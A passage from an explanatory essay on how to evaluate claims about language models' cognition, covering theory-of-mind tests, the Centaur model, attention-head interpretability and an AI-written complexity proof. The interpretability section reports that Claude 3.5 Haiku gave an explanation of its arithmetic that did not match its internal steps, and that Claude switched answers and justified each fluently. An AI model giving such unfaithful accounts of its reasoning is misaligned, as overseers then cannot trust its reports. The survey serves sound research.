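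The models did suggest something new about people. They leaned further towards attributing a false belief to John after "John thinks the book is in the..." than after "John looks for the book in the...". The researchers then checked the human data and found the same tendency, about as strong as in the models. Exposure to language could therefore explain people's response to the verb, but it does not yet fully explain their ability to keep track of what others believe.

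### Centaur and the choices people make

Theory-of-mind tests have right answers, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, set out to predict what people choose, including their mistakes. They further trained Meta's language model Llama on psychology experiments written out as text. The experiments covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks (Pirolli, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). The resulting model, Centaur, outperformed the specialised models that psychologists had built for single tasks.

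One of the tasks, called the two-step task, shows what such a prediction involves. A player picks one of two options, each of which usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes to the other's. The player then makes another choice, which may win a reward. Suppose a player picks the first option, lands in the second option's usual stage, and wins. A player who simply repeats rewarded choices will pick the first option again, while one who plans will switch to the second, because it leads to that stage more often. People range from pure repeaters to pure planners.

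*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives Centaur's average error on this task as 0.51. The error for each choice is

−ln(probability given to the choice the person made),

so guessing between two options gives −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. An average of 0.51 is what a model would get by giving 60% to the person's actual choice every time. When Centaur played the game by itself, its runs also included repeaters, planners and mixtures of the two, in proportions close to those of people.

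Because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to reproduce human choices, including errors, its resemblance to people is weak evidence that people use the same mechanism. The same is true of the errors that Lake and Baroni trained into their network.

Pirolli objects that Centaur leads towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition". The 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, though he notes that its makers tempered this claim in the version they published in 2025. Newell and Simon had wanted a program whose steps were the theory, but Centaur's weights contain no explicit steps that a psychologist could dispute.

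In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur was following the task. They removed the instructions from the transcripts, or replaced them with ones that told it to give the same answer every time. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the participants' original choices better than the specialised models did. They concluded that it had learned patterns in the responses and did not properly understand the instructions.

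The test without instructions is the more convincing of the two. It shows that a model can predict well without knowing what the task is, because a person's earlier choices already reveal a good deal about the next one. The test with the false order is harder to interpret, because Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and a transcript in which someone keeps ignoring an order is good reason to expect them to continue.

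Psychologists can still use Centaur as a benchmark for their theories. If it predicts people's choices much better than a theory does, those choices contain some regularity that the theory has missed, and researchers then have to identify it.

### Looking inside

Part of the dispute about theory of mind in language models comes from people asking different questions. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish between whether a model matches human behaviour and whether it matches the computations behind that behaviour. Scores can show only whether the behaviour matches.

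In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) investigated the computations, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 1,920 attention heads, which carry information from some words in a text to others. The researchers wrote pairs of stories that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice sees an object move. They copied one head's output from the first story into the second and measured how far the model's answer shifted, much as Jenner and colleagues had done with squares on a chessboard.

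Attention heads in the middle layers signalled whether Alice's belief still matched the world, and a largely separate group of later heads retrieved the old or the new location accordingly. When the researchers changed the signal, the later heads moved their attention from one location to the other.

They then tried two tasks that involve no beliefs. In one, a photograph shows where an object was before someone moved it. The other uses the programming language Python, where "b = a" gives a list a second name, so a later change to a also changes b, while "b = a.copy()" preserves the old list. Mostly the same middle-layer heads were involved in all three tasks. When added to belief stories, the signal measured on photograph stories shifted the model's answers at least as much as the signal measured on belief stories did. The Python signal had about three-quarters of that effect. Signals transferred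 to the Python task had less than 40% of the effect of its own signal.

In people, a region near the back of the right side of the brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, and many neuroscientists take this as a sign that the brain has machinery specifically for thinking about minds. If they are right, Qwen gets the same answers as people partly by a more general method. Test scores could not have revealed this difference. Sahin and colleagues say the model may also have some computations specific to beliefs. They examined two older models, not the best ones of 2026.

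Asking a model how it reached an answer is no substitute for this work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Its training text is full of that explanation, and nothing in its training had required its explanations to match its internal steps.

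Reasoning written before an answer is more informative, because it often changes the answer, as it did in Ackerman's game. But de Haan and colleagues cite evidence that models leave out part of what influenced them. Their transcripts also show how easily a model can produce an explanation to fit its answer. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and explained that the label would override his memory. Asked "Why?", it changed its answer to toys and justified that just as fluently.

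### A theorem that people had not proved

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs establish that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

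The proofs refute the view that only people can produce mathematics of this importance. A computer program can check every step, so the proofs' correctness does not depend on what anyone believes about the systems that wrote them. The systems can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had found it before.

The proofs do not show how the systems found them. A finished proof shows why a theorem is true but leaves out the false starts, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Logic Theorist and Wang's program proved the same theorems by different methods, and nobody could have distinguished the programs by looking at a list of the theorems they proved. To learn how the systems find proofs, researchers would need records of their attempts, experiments on their internal activity, and comparisons between their errors and those mathematicians make on similar problems.

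Such a result is also weak evidence about other abilities. GPT-5 matched people at outguessing an employer but failed to notice that Adu could see a flower. A person who reasoned about an opponent's expectations would probably notice the flower, because the two abilities tend to go together in people, though they may not in models.

### Human traits and human methods

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that words for human traits are common, and increasingly so, in work on language models. They think these words carry assumptions, such as that a model must reason in ordinary language. Ullman thinks that because people readily see minds, as they see faces in clouds, researchers should start with a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind.

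LLaMA2's result on the faux pas test is the best argument against attributing human traits to models. Its answers looked like those of someone unusually sensitive to what others don't know, but one change to the question showed that they didn't reflect such sensitivity. The score is easy to misread because people who do well on the test normally do have this ability.

The opposite bias is to demand that a machine do things in a human way before crediting it with doing them at all. Millière (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describes two forms of it. One is to overlook an obstacle unrelated to the ability in question, such as GPT-4's noncommittal answers about the curtains. The other, which he calls mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a strategy as not genuine because people don't use it.

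Against this bias, Lupyan points out that his five-year-old uses language very well but can't draw a syntactic tree or say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Yet critics have treated a language model's failure to draw one as evidence that it lacks the principles of language. A standard that people can fail despite having an ability does not measure that ability. Lupyan also recalls a short story in which bears start making fires. One could insist that the bears' fire isn't real, or reconsider what making fire requires.

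Kosinski's dilemma seems less forced if we separate ability from mechanism. Ullman argues that we can accept a test as valid for children and still doubt a machine that passes it, because children hear far less language than a language model is trained on, and we have reason to think their minds are built differently. This is a sound argument about mechanism, since the same score can be strong evidence about one kind of system and weak evidence about another, but it is less persuasive about ability. If a model tracks beliefs correctly in new stories, new games and altered wordings, its unusual training is no reason to deny that it can track them.

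Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend the approach used by researchers who study animals. Those researchers have long disagreed about whether to prefer the simplest explanation of clever behaviour, and have made progress mainly by designing experiments that rule out one alternative at a time. Qwen uses some of the same machinery for beliefs, photographs and lists, which makes it a good test of both biases. The model's correct answers don't show that it has a human faculty for understanding minds. Nor does the fact that the same heads track photographs show that it isn't really tracking beliefs, since noticing that a representation no longer fits the world is part of what the task requires.

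### Questions for the next claim

1. Does the claim say that a machine can do something, that it can be done only in that way, or that people do it in that way? Wang's program left the Logic Theorist's success standing but refuted the idea that only selective search could find such proofs.
2. Who supplied the difficult part? Dreyfus raised this about the operators that Newell and Simon had sorted for their planning program.
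3. Does the result survive new wording and new examples? GPT-3.5 passed the story of Sam's bag until Ullman made the bag transparent.
4. Did people take the same test? Ullman's changes seemed trivial until 757 people failed on half of them.
5. Could something simpler get the same score? A program that only counted short sequences of words did as well as a transformer on questions.
6. How much experience did the system need? GPT-3 did better than smaller models on parasitic gaps, but it had read what a child would take about 10,000 years to hear.
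7. Would a different mechanism produce the same result? On Lake and Baroni's invented language, a program with explicit rules predicted people's answers as well as their network did.
8. Has anyone changed the system's internal activity, or only asked the system to explain itself? Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, and researchers who traced the sum found two other routes to the answer.
9. If the system failed, does the reason apply to others? The 1986 network could not tell "algal" from "algalgal" because of its code, which later networks did not share.
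10. How old is the result? Networks failed on the withheld "jump" commands in 2017 and had mastered them by 2023.
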